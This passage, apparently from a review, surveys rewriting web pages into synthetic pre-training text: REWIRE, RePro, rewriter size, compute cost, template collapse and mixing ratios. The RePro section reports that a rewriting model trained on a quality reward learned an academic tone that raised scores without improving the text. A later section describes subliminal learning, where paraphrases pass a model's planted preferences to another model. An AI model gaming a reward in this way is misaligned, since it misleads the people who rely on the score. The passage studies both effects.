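The team emphasises the top row, where replacing half of the good raw text with rewritten poor pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, although the poor pages scored only 8.83 on their own. They conclude that rewriting turns noisy pages into useful training text. With DCLM as the raw text, however, the same rewrites lowered the score by more than a point. A developer who already had DCLM would have done better not to rewrite the poor pages, at least while there was enough DCLM to train on. In every row, rewriting good pages gave better results than rewriting poor ones.

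This experiment also put rewritten rejected pages at a disadvantage, because good text was plentiful. Training on 21 billion tokens uses only a tiny part of DCLM, so the rewrites replaced good text that would have been new to the model. Rewriting rejected pages makes more sense when the alternative is a fifth or sixth pass over the same good ones.

### REWIRE

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested that situation with a method called REWIRE. They began with the pages that DCLM's developers had before applying their classifier. Rule-based filters had already removed the worst of the web, so these pages were mediocre rather than terrible. The usual next step is to keep the best tenth, as DCLM's classifier ranks them, and discard everything else. REWIRE works on the whole pool:

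1. A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads a page and works out what the text is for and what it would take to achieve that purpose.
2. The model writes an improved version. It treats the page as a first draft, and may fill gaps or expand on points.
3. A second classifier ranks the rewrites. The team trained it to tell the same instruction data and Reddit explanations that DCLM used from random rewrites, and they kept the best tenth.
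4. The team mixed these with the best tenth of the raw pages.

The pool was kept small enough that a model trained on the best raw tenth had to go through that tenth four times. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

| Training text | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the raw pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best fifth of the raw pages | 28.2 | 36.3 | n/a |
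| Best tenth of a raw pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |
| Best tenth of the rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | n/a |
| Best tenth of each, in equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Best tenth of each, 60% raw | n/a | 37.5 | n/a |

Adding rewrites improved results, but loosening the filter to admit the next-best raw pages did not. The headline gains were 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points, in order of model size. At seven billion parameters, the largest size, the mixture also did better than a raw pool twice as big. The middle model's gain depends on the 60:40 mix and was 0.2 points with equal parts, so the trend with model size is less smooth than these figures make it look.

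About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages outside the best raw tenth, which the team presents as evidence of recycling. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 90%, so the original page's score barely affected whether its rewrite passed. But the second classifier measures how much a rewrite resembles an answer or an explanation, which a 70-billion-parameter model can produce from almost anything. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model made up more of the content when a page was very short or a jumble of product listings. Some of the gain may therefore come from information Llama learned in training rather than from the original pages.

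Nguyen and colleagues also compared REWIRE with Nemotron-CC's question-answer text. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the question-answer text scored 38.0 on MMLU, against 25.1 for the best tenth of raw text and 28.5 for the equal mixture of raw and REWIRE text. Its average across 22 tests was 36.3, no better than with raw text. The researchers attribute the MMLU result to the text having a similar format to the test, and the lack of improvement in the average supports this explanation. However, their own 7B model shows a similar pattern, with its MMLU score rising from 32.6 to 44.7, far more than its average. REWIRE's prompt doesn't ask for questions, but a classifier trained to favour instruction data could keep text that resembles answers.

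Two further results support rewriting mediocre pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of text with lower educational scores into 73 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose to train a small German model. Training on the rewrites alone worked about as well as training on original pages with higher scores. Yu and Xiong, who trained a rewriting model to stay faithful to its source, found that training on their best rewrites alone worked better than training on the best raw text. A mixture did better still, so they regard rewrites as a complement to good raw pages.

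These studies probably disagree partly because they define "poor" pages differently. Nguyen and colleagues and the German team rewrote mostly mediocre pages, while Niklaus and colleagues used pages from the bottom of the quality scale. NVIDIA's low tier is similar to the latter, since it includes a page only if all three classifiers rank it in roughly the worst third. A rewriting model needs some content to work with, which a badly written page can have but near-empty boilerplate lacks. This explanation is tentative because the rewriting models also differed, ranging from one billion to 70 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that the tiers NVIDIA skipped were worth trying.

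### Letting a model decide page by page

A policy for a whole tier treats every page in it alike, but a single page can contain both a useful explanation and rubbish. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that splits documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and decides whether to drop, keep or clean each one. The heaviest form of cleaning expands on the text and adds relevant knowledge. In *ReScraper* (2026), one small model reads all the visible text of a page, removes menus and footers, and then keeps, edits, rewrites or deletes what remains. The model can only remove text unless it is rewriting, so most operations preserve the original writer's words.

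In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a language model the raw HTML of a page and a written description of useful training text. The model either turns the page into such text or discards it. This replaces the usual extraction program and the classifiers, and NVIDIA's experiments suggest that pipelines lose much good text at those steps. From the same pool of crawled pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte when trained on this text than on either alternative.

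Running a language model over the whole web would be too slow, so Liang trained three much smaller models to imitate it, the largest with 68 million parameters. Their combined decisions about what to discard matched the language model's 94.6% of the time. Training language models on text from this faster system lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger sizes. The system produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

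Models this small are suited to labelling text rather than composing it, so Atlantic-CC probably consists mostly of the pages' own words. If so, its lead comes from better extraction and selection, and a developer should improve those before rewriting documents. However, lower bits per byte do not show that a model answers questions better, because bits per byte and test scores can diverge, as they did for WRAP.

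### What developers of large models disclose

It is usually hard to tell from a technical report how much rewritten text a model was trained on. Niklaus and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, but "synthetic" covers more than rewriting. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes 8.2 trillion training tokens that include synthetic text, some generated from existing documents and some from a topic.

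Rough shares can be estimated for four projects. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model whose developers reused part of Nemotron-CC. *K2-V2* (2025) and its successor *K2-Horizon* (2026) describe open models from an institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters.

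| Source | Text disclosed | Size of corpus or run | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-V2* | Question-answer pairs from web documents, 950 billion words | 12 trillion tokens | 10% |
| *KORMo* | Nemotron-CC rewrites, 1 trillion tokens | 3.5 trillion tokens | 29% |
| Sirovatka and colleagues | Rewritten web text, 6.5 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 33% |
| *K2-Horizon* | Synthetic text of all kinds, 10 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens | At most 45% |

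The first figure assumes about 1.3 tokens per word and that the model trained on each pair once. The figure for Trinity Large is a share of the prepared mixture, and the model trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mixture. The 45% total for *K2-Horizon* includes mathematical solutions, code reasoning and games, so rewritten text must make up less than that.

In the first of two K2 projects less than a year apart, the developers described themselves as conservative about synthetic text in pre-training and used only synthetic text derived from existing documents. For the second model, they generated about ten trillion synthetic tokens, and they present the result as proof that such text can be a major part of pre-training data.

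Some projects rewrite high-quality documents, and others rewrite pages that were rejected. The Nemotron-CC text in KORMo comes from high-quality pages, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes turning encyclopedia articles and specialised scientific documents into problems and explanations during a later stage of training. *Youtu-VL 2.0* describes rewriting rejected pages, using a different persona for each rewrite to vary the style.

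## Choosing the rewriting model and checking its output

Rewriting models in the projects described so far range from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A larger model costs more to run, and the evidence that it produces better training text is weak beyond a fairly small size, though one might expect it to follow the prompt better and make fewer mistakes. Studies disagree about what that size is.

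### How large the rewriting model needs to be

Maini and colleagues had four models rewrite text using the same prompt, trained a 345-million-parameter model on each one's output for 30 billion tokens, and compared perplexity on the Pile. The smallest rewriting model was T5-base, an older Google model with about 220 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on rewrites by the largest, Vicuna 13B. Training on T5-base's text gave clearly the worst perplexity of the four, though still better than training on raw C4 alone. Text from Qwen 1.8B and Mistral 7B gave better perplexity than text from Vicuna. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and Vicuna is fine-tuned from a weaker base model than Mistral's.

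In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens, with rewrites making up at most 20% of the data and raw text the rest. The 8B model's rewrites consistently gave a lower validation loss than the 3B model's. With the 70B model's rewrites, the loss was about the same as with the 8B model's for question-answer text and higher for Wikipedia-style text.

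Niklaus and colleagues compared five sizes of Gemma 3, with the same set-up as their comparison of forms. The table gives the average scores for two prompts, the math problem and REWIRE's guided rewrite. The third column gives the math problem's average with DROP as the only reading test, because SQuAD scores vary so much.

| Gemma 3 size | Math prompt, average | Math prompt, without SQuAD | Math prompt, GSM8K | Guided rewrite, average |
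|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 13.80 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 13.29 |
| 1B | 15.31 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 13.73 |
| 4B | 15.06 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 14.58 |
| 12B | 14.68 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 14.33 |
| 27B | 14.76 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 14.24 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that 270 million parameters are too few and that gains stop at about a billion. The first column supports this, but the 1B model leads only because of SQuAD, where its text gave a score of 53.8, compared with 42.1 for the 27B model's text. Without SQuAD, the three larger models score slightly higher than the 1B model. On GSM8K, the test closest to the prompt's task, the score rose with every increase in model size. So a larger rewriting model probably does write better math problems, though the average doesn't show it.

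The team also says that SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own family of small models, follows the same trend. With the tutorial prompt, its score rose from 12.69 at 135 million parameters to 14.45 at 360 million and 15.88 at 1.7 billion. The scores were still rising at the largest size, so we can't tell from them where the gains stop.

The FAQ prompt is the closest of these tests to question-answer rewriting, and the larger model did worse on it. Text from Gemma 12B scored 13.87 with good source pages and 13.28 with poor ones, while text from Gemma 1B scored 14.45 and 14.39. The 12B model's summaries also did worse than the 1B model's, but its continuations of good pages scored about a point higher. The study has no explanation for this. This is a guess, but larger models may condense more, which would hurt a summary or an FAQ and hardly affect a continuation.

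Nguyen and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter model for REWIRE. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the argument was that rewriting poor pages takes the reasoning ability of a large model. REWIRE's prompt is demanding because the model has to make a plan and question it before writing. Gemma did better with this prompt at 4B than at 1B, so a harder task seems to raise the minimum size, though not to anywhere near 70B. Yu and Xiong got a similar result when they repeated REWIRE with Qwen3-4B. A 400-million-parameter model trained on the output scored 0.199 on their scale, compared with 0.201 for the original 70B output and 0.190 for raw text. The 70B output also had the advantage of coming from a separate set of pages, which enlarged the pool.

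In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) cite six earlier reports for their view that rewriting seems to be a simple skill that stops improving past a certain model size. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter and found that its rewrites helped more when they made the model being trained five times larger. This is evidence against the worry that rewriting only helps models much weaker than the rewriter.

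These studies disagree less than they appear to. Kang and colleagues measured loss on held-out text, which is sensitive to small changes in how well a model predicts ordinary prose. This measure could well detect a difference between 3B and 8B rewriting models that a dozen noisy benchmarks would miss. Prompts also differ in difficulty, and a 1.8B model from one developer may be better at rewriting than a 3B model from another. For question-answer rewriting, a recent model with 1 to 8 billion parameters looks like a sensible choice. Neither of the direct tests, on question-answer text by Kang and colleagues and on FAQs by Niklaus and colleagues, found a benefit from anything larger.

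### What rewriting costs

Computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The A100 and the H100 are successive generations of NVIDIA's data-centre processor, and an H100 does very roughly two to three times as much work per hour as an A100. The figures below come from Maini and colleagues for the first row, Niklaus and colleagues for REWIRE and FinePhrase, and Yu and Xiong for the rest. RePro is Yu and Xiong's own method.

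| Project | Rewriting model | Processor | Tokens | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP, 2024 | Mistral 7B | A100 | 85 billion | 25,000 | 294 |
| WRAP, later estimate | Mistral 7B | H100 | 72 billion | 2,095 | 29 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | H100 | 400 billion | 352,000 | 880 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | H100 | 486 billion | 14,700 | 30 |
| RePro | OLMo 2 1B | H100 | 72 billion | 727 | 10 |
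| RePro | Qwen3 4B | H100 | 72 billion | 1,728 | 24 |

The 72 billion figures refer to source tokens, while WRAP's 85 billion and FinePhrase's 486 billion refer to output tokens, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the large ones are real. REWIRE cost about 29 times as much per token as FinePhrase, and WRAP's method became about ten times cheaper with newer processors and software.

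The figures in the last column also apply only if the developer uses everything the model writes. REWIRE and RePro keep only the best tenth of the rewrites, so each billion tokens used for training takes about 8,800 GPU-hours with REWIRE and 100 with the version of RePro that needs less compute. FinePhrase did not filter its output in this way, so it needs the fewest GPU-hours of the three per token used.

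Whether rewriting pays for itself depends on how much training it saves. Suppose that rewriting costs C, that a training run on raw text costs T, and that a model trained with rewrites reaches the same quality s times faster. Each run then saves T × (1 − 1/s), and the rewriting has paid for itself after this many runs:

n = C / (T × (1 − 1/s))

Maini and colleagues estimate that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 A100-hours (T). But at their stated speed of 0.5 million tokens per second on 64 GPUs, the run would take 600,000 seconds, or 167 hours, which is about 10,700 GPU-hours. The threefold speed-up they claim would then save about 7,100 GPU-hours per run, so it would take four runs to recover the 25,000 used for rewriting. With their own estimate of T, it would take seven. If the true speed-up is only 1.5, which is quite possible given how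 flat the learning curves were, it would take about seven runs even with T at 10,700 GPU-hours.

Training a larger model takes more compute, but rewriting the text takes the same amount, so a training speed-up is more likely to make up for the rewriting. Maini and colleagues argue that a single training run of a 13-billion-parameter model could save enough to cover it. Their estimate of 30,000 GPU-hours for that run is slightly too low to support this, because a threefold speed-up would save only 20,000. But training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the corrected figure for a 13-billion-parameter model, ten times larger than a 1.3-billion-parameter one, is about 107,000 GPU-hours. One run would then save almost three times the compute used for rewriting. This assumes that the speed-up holds at 13 billion parameters, and they measured it only up to 1.3 billion.

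Rewriting is much easier to justify when it takes less compute. At FinePhrase's rate, 85 billion tokens would take about 2,600 H100-hours, equivalent to perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 A100-hours, and the compute saved in a single training run of WRAP's size would roughly offset that. REWIRE's 352,000 hours would be enough for more than 30 such runs, even before allowing for its faster processors. Maini and colleagues add that rewriting can use idle processors one at a time, whereas training needs many of them connected by a fast network. A GPU-hour of rewriting is therefore often cheaper than a GPU-hour of training.

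A developer who is short of good text faces a different choice, because more training may not be a useful way to spend the money. Yu and Xiong tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They gave the raw-text baseline as much computation as RePro had used for rewriting and training together, enough to train on 115 billion tokens instead of 29 billion. The baseline scored 0.279 and RePro 0.297. But the baseline was not strong. It drew on the best 40% of the raw pages, and a run a quarter as long on only the best 10% had scored higher, at 0.286.

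The results for the 2.8-billion-parameter models are better evidence. Training 50% longer on the best raw pages raised the score only from 0.354 to 0.356, while RePro had already reached 0.367 in the shorter run. At that stage, using computation to rewrite pages improved the score more than using it to repeat them.

### Common failures and how to catch them

A rewriting model given a long passage tends to summarise it and lose detail, which is why WRAP limited passages to 300 tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, web pages averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style rewrites only 708. Some of the difference is boilerplate, so length is only a rough sign of lost detail. Yu and Xiong checked 30,000 pages more directly. A language model listed the key points of each page and classified each one as supported, omitted or contradicted by the rewrite. This check would need a more lenient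 standard for question-answer text, since eight questions can't cover everything on a long page, but it would still show whether the questions cover only the opening.

**Stock phrases.** A script can remove stock openings, as WRAP's did. NVIDIA's Diverse QA prompt makes this easier by dictating the opening line, so the exact text to delete is known in advance. But models also add comments about their output elsewhere in the text. In one of FinePhrase's published samples, an FAQ about heart monitors ends with a paragraph about how the FAQs answer the key questions. For the same page, the table prompt produced a description of a table but no table. A script that checks only the first sentence would miss both problems.

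**Invented or altered facts.** The same FAQ asks whether insurance covers the devices and answers that some plans do, which seems more like a guess than something from the page. Similarity scores like those Maini and colleagues computed would not reveal this. FineInstructions limited the risk by having the model copy most of each answer from the page. A developer could also have another model answer each question from the passage alone and discard the pairs where the two answers disagree. This roughly doubles the work, so it makes most sense on a sample.

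Arithmetic is easier to verify because a program can recalculate it. Niklaus and colleagues did this for the math prompt and found that 57.3% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, compared with 78.9% of Qwen 3's.

### Template collapse

Rewrites that are each acceptable may still be too alike. A rewriting model sometimes gives much of its output the same opening or structure, which Niklaus and colleagues call template collapse. They suspect that a model soon stops learning much from such uniform text. For each of six small models, they compared the first ten characters of 10,000 outputs from the math prompt. The last column gives the average score of models trained on each family's text, over all four of the team's own prompts.

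| Rewriting model | Distinct openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 15.54 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 14.49 |

7,619 of Qwen 3's outputs began identically, and its text gave the lowest score. SmolLM2 followed the format much less consistently. In a smaller sample of 1,000 outputs per model, all of Qwen 3's had a separate problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's problems had complete solutions. Almost a quarter of SmolLM2's supposed math problems contained no digits. Yet its text gave the best score by a full point. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than following the format.

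The other four models do not fit the explanation well. Falcon 3 had the second-fewest openings and the second-best score, and Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but scored nearly as low as Qwen 3. Across the team's experiments, the correlation between rigid formatting and the trained model's score was negative but weak (−0.29).

Ten characters is also very little text to compare. Qwen 3's usual opening was the word "Problem:" in bold, a natural heading for a math problem, and the text after it could vary a lot. The smaller sample may be more informative. In it, 115 of Qwen 3's 1,000 outputs shared the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The difference is still clear, but it affects about a tenth of Qwen 3's outputs rather than three quarters.

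Other differences between the models could explain SmolLM2's success. Niklaus and colleagues point out that its developers had included rewriting tasks in its instruction tuning. Its failure to follow the prompt may also have helped more directly. Given a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it produced questions about who he was and why he mattered instead of the requested calculation. Ordinary questions like these are good practice for SQuAD, where the model trained on SmolLM2's text scored 8 points higher than the next best. If DROP is the only reading test counted, SmolLM2's lead falls from 2.1 points to 1.2 over Qwen 3 and from 1.0 to 0.5 over Falcon 3.

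An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by removing or varying the headings in Qwen 3's output and training on it again. In the meantime, a developer can easily check for repetition by counting repeated openings, and can reduce it by using several prompts or rewriting models. Choosing an error-prone model on purpose would be a mistake, since nothing in these results suggests that the wrong sums were useful.

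### Training a model to rewrite faithfully

All these models came with general instruction tuning and learned what to do from the prompt. Yu and Xiong instead trained a small model specifically to rewrite, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward. Their method, RePro, works as follows:

1. Take about 41,000 web pages that a quality-rating model, DataMan, gives less than the top score of 5.
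2. Have the rewriting model produce eight versions of a page.
3. Score each version with the reward below.
4. Compare each score with the average of the eight, and adjust the model to make the better versions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.
5. After 2,000 such updates, use the model to rewrite the whole corpus.

The reward has one part for quality and three for faithfulness:

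reward = 3 × (quality of rewrite − quality of original) + similarity + structure + length

The last three terms are each 1 or 0. Similarity is 1 if the rewrite scores at least 0.65 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Structure is 1 if another model classifies the rewrite as keeping the page's general layout. Length is 1 if the rewrite is at most a quarter longer than the original.

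Suppose the paragraph about the ferry house at Tarn Ness has a quality score of 3. A faithful rewrite that raises the score to 4 earns 3 points for quality and 1 each for similarity, layout and length, a total of 6. Another version invents a history of the ferrymen and doubles the length, but it keeps the layout and reads well enough to score 5. It earns 6 points for quality, 1 for layout and none for similarity or length, a total of 7. An invented passage can therefore earn more than a faithful one if it improves quality enough. A very short summary would also pass the length test, and only the similarity test would count against it.

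The faithfulness terms worked better than this example suggests. Quality and faithfulness improved together during training, and the share of pages with the top quality score rose from 20% to 60%. Average similarity was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the same model with only a prompt. The rewrites supported 95% of the original pages' key points and omitted up to 92% fewer of them than WRAP's or REWIRE's. However, this check looks only for the original pages' key points, so it does not count facts that the rewrites add.

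The results with trained models also favour faithfulness. Yu and Xiong mixed the best rewrites and the best raw pages equally.

| Trained model | Raw text | REWIRE (70B) | RePro (1B) | RePro (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.363 |

RePro's gain over raw text was more than double REWIRE's at every size, although its rewriting models had only 1 and 4 billion parameters. Training the 1B rewriting model took only 29 H100-hours. When Yu and Xiong removed the three faithfulness terms, the score at 400 million parameters fell from 0.217 to 0.195. Describing the rewards in the prompt instead of training on them gave 0.199. Fine-tuning on 50,000 rewrites by GPT-4o gave 0.192 with the ordinary prompt and 0.203 with the more detailed one.

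A quality score that works for selecting pages can fail as a reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever text the score overrates. When Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with DCLM's classifier as the reward, the model learned to write in an academic tone that raised its scores without improving the text.

RePro as it stands can't produce question-answer text, because turning a page of prose into questions would lose the point for structure and perhaps the one for similarity. RePro had a smaller lead over question-answer rewriting than over REWIRE. The question-answer text that Yu and Xiong tested scored 0.208 and did better than both versions of RePro on reading comprehension and world knowledge. The obvious next step is to train a small model to write questions and answers, with a reward that checks each answer against the source. Yu and Xiong did not try this, but their results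 suggest it could be cheaper and more faithful than a prompt alone.

### What else the trained model may inherit

The choice of rewriting model affects the wording of the text, what gets left out and, in question-answer rewriting, which questions are included. Through each of these, a model trained on the text could pick up something from the rewriting model. Knowledge transfer is the most discussed case, and the jump in WRAP's TruthfulQA score may be an example. But training on rewrites can help even when the rewriting model has no more knowledge than the model being trained. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rewrites.

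The rewriting model's errors and style can also carry over into its output. Yu and Xiong report that REWIRE's output often contains phrases such as "To understand the context of the". They think such explanations may help with reading comprehension but reduce variety. Of the rewriting methods they tested, only RePro improved language understanding over raw text at all three model sizes, which they attribute to its output staying closest to human writing. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text uses a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web. They also warn that biases and false statements could carry over, but they did not test for either. Maini and colleagues suggest that developers could also use rewriting to build qualities such as fairness into the training data.

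Traits may also pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how a researcher gives one model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves cats, then collects its responses to unrelated requests and trains a second model on them. Even when these responses are only continuations of number sequences, the second model sometimes starts to favour cats too.

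Rewriting web pages is closer to paraphrasing than to continuing number sequences, and paraphrases can also pass on a trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text on other subjects. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, despite strict filtering for faithfulness and even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers also passed to Llama 3.1 8B through paraphrases of a common instruction dataset. A single direction in the model's internal activations accounted for this second effect.

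If this happens in pre-training, checking facts will not prevent it, because every paraphrase may be accurate. But there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect there. In these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the first model a strong preference, and the second was apparently an existing model that they fine-tuned. Subliminal learning is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, but a model trained from scratch is usually unrelated to the model that rewrote its text. Pre-training also mixes in a lot of raw text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, ordinary pre-training, which adjusts all the parameters, may be largely unaffected. The risk seems greatest for a developer who has a model rewrite text and then continues training a closely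 related model on the result.

None of these experiments concerns question-answer rewriting, which might pass on more of the rewriting model's opinions than paraphrasing does because the model also chooses the questions. A model with strong views on public spending could generate a question about what the ferry house cost the county, while another model generates one about the gales, and both could give accurate answers. A developer could test for this at modest cost by having one model rewrite the same pages twice, once with an instruction to hold a particular opinion and once without. The developer would then train a small model on each set and compare the two models' answers to questions about that opinion.

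## How much rewritten text to mix with raw text

Developers also have to choose the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from rewritten text. WRAP used equal parts of raw and rewritten text. In later experiments, the best share of rewritten text ranged from under 10% to 80%, partly because researchers measured success in different ways.

### A thousand small models

The largest study of mixing ratios is the one by Kang and colleagues, at Meta and Virginia Tech. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their raw text was Common Crawl pages with no quality filter. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct turn samples of these pages into three kinds of text:

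- Wikipedia-style rewrites, about 550 tokens long on average.
- Question-answer rewrites of about the same length. The prompt asks for pairs that cover everything in the document.
- Textbook-style text. The model drafted a ten-chapter outline on the subject of a page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

The question-answer text was not very good. In a published sample made from an advertisement for a car part, the answer to a question about the stock unit's cooling area is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

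In the main runs, one of these kinds of text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the tokens, and raw text made up the rest. The team judged each model by its loss on human-written text: 14 parts of the Pile, none of them code or mathematics, and a set of Wikipedia articles. They did not use question-answering tests, which they list as one of the study's limitations.

### How to read a speed-up off two curves

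For models with one billion parameters, the team fitted a curve to the results for each mixture:

loss = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens. B sets how much loss more training text can remove, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as D grows. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Kang and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and used them to predict the loss at 200 billion. The predictions were off by 0.41% on average.

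The speed-up is the number of tokens that raw text needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that the mixture needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is in billions of tokens and both curves have B = 2 and β = 0.5, but E is 2.5 for raw text and 2.4 for the mixture. After 400 billion tokens of raw text, the loss is 2/√400 + 2.5 = 2.6. The mixture reaches the same loss after 100 billion tokens, because 2/√100 + 2.4 = 2.6, so the speed-up is 4.

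| Raw tokens | Loss | Tokens of the mixture for the same loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.70 | 44 billion | 2.25 |
| 400 billion | 2.60 | 100 billion | 4 |
| 1,600 billion | 2.55 | 178 billion | 9 |

The mixture's loss is 0.1 lower than raw text's at every budget, but the speed-up quadruples because the raw curve gets flatter. Past 400 billion tokens, the mixture reaches a loss that raw text would never reach. The speed-up also depends heavily on E. If the mixture's E were 2.45 instead of 2.4, the speed-up in the last row would be 4 instead of 9.

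### About a third, judged by loss

Kang and colleagues report that a mixture with one third rewritten text reaches the same loss as raw text 5 to 10 times faster "at larger data budgets", but they do not specify the budgets. Their plots extend the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times more than any model in the study was trained on, so some of the speed-up may be a forecast. The claim that the mixture is better at all has stronger support, since it held in the actual runs.

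Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on raw text. Mixtures with 33% and 67% rewritten text gave similar results, though 67% was slightly better in longer training and slightly worse for larger models. The share mattered more for textbook-style text. A mixture with one third textbook-style text did better than raw text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds remained worse.

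The team also fitted a joint curve with a term for model size, A / N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The mixture with one third Wikipedia-style text had the lowest irreducible loss, while raw text alone and question-answer text alone had the two highest. Question-answer text alone probably did poorly because a model trained only on it gets little practice at predicting novels or court opinions, and more of the same text would not help much. This is not evidence against including question-answer text in a mixture, because every mixture had a lower estimated irreducible loss than raw text.

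To find the best share more precisely, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, on 1 to 50 billion tokens. For Wikipedia-style text, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For question-answer text, it was about 50% for the smallest models and token budgets and fell towards 30% for the largest. These runs tested no shares between 20% and 50%, so the 30% must be an estimate between those points, perhaps guided by the main runs at 33%. Shares of 33% and 67% gave similar results, so an error of ten points would probably make little difference.

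It isn't obvious why a third works well. Kang and colleagues compared how often each token appears in the training and test text, and found that rewriting does not bring the two closer. Raw Common Crawl was the closest match. However, they found some tokens that are common in the test text and rare in one kind of training text. For example, a full stop followed by a blank line is rare in their Common Crawl text, and a model trained on that text predicts the token badly. Part of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from better coverage of tokens such as paragraph breaks.

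### More than half, judged by tests

Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text in the same set-up they used to compare formats, training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. They used SmolLM2 to rewrite the text, and each score is an average over the four structured formats (math problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials). The 0% score is their separate result for training on the same raw text alone.

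| Rewritten share | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 20% | 15.2 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 40% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 70% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

The team reports that performance peaks at 60 to 80%, but the differences from 60% upwards are too small to interpret. FAQs and tutorials levelled off at 60%, while math problems and tables did best at 70 or 80%.

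Raising the share of rewritten text from 0% to 10% increased the score by 3.3 points, about two thirds of the whole gain, with only 2 billion rewritten tokens. A model can't have learned many facts from so little text, but it could have learned how to respond to a question, which Jang and colleagues found takes few examples. The slower rise from 20% to 60% more likely reflects something that takes more text to learn.

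### What raw text restores

Niklaus and colleagues also trained models on rewritten text alone, this time using Gemma 3 1B as the rewriting model. Mixing in raw text raised the average score for all four formats. It rose from 13.12 to 14.45 for FAQs, from 12.32 to 14.30 for tutorials and from 13.74 to 14.83 for tables, but only from 15.20 to 15.31 for math problems.

| Test | Raw text only | FAQs only | Half FAQs, half raw |
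|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 34.5 | 41.0 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 11.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 17.3 | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 11.8 | 13.1 | 14.5 |

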